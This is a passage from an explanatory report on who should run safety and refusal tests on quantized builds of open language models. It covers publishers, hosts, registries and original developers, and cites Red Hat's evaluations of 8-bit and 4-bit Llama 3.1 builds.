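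This would stop broken files from reaching users, but it sets a low bar. A build that solves 17 of 164 problems may have lost most of its original ability, and the test includes no harmful requests. Registries could add a short refusal test for their most downloaded builds, where a fault would affect the most people.

Whoever makes and publishes the build should have the main responsibility for safety tests. They chose the rounding method and needed the original weights to apply it, so they are usually well placed to compare the build with the original model. A company that serves the build should then test its own service, because nobody else knows its cache precision, software and settings. A hobbyist who quantizes a model for private use needn't certify anything.

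The original developer can greatly reduce the computing these tests need by publishing the reference build's results for each prompt. A third party could then run a paired test without loading the original model, which may need many GPUs if it is large. For harmful requests, the developer can withhold the replies and publish only whether the model complied, as Kaya did. But publishing the prompts makes it easier to tune a build to pass, so the developer or a regulator should keep some private.

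Developers of open models also know that others will quantize their models, so it seems reasonable to expect developers to test a few common 4-bit formats before release and warn users about any that fail. Qwen's own GGUF files for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B include only two of the four low-bit formats that failed in Ollama's library, and both work in Qwen's versions. According to Patodiya, Qwen also warns in its quantization guide that some low-bit mixtures "just" don't work.

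Some companies already test the builds they publish. Red Hat, a third party, evaluated the 8-bit and 4-bit versions it made of Meta's Llama 3.1, and released answers to individual questions as well as averages. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* reanalysed 309 comparisons from these data and found that 17.2% established equivalence within two points and 6.1% showed a significant difference. In 77.7%, the test was too small to show either.

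OpenAI released gpt-oss already quantized, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3. If the developers ran their tests on the final low-precision weights, the results apply to the build that users download. A hosting company that serves those files unchanged can then rely on the developer's results and has to test only the effects of its own software and settings.
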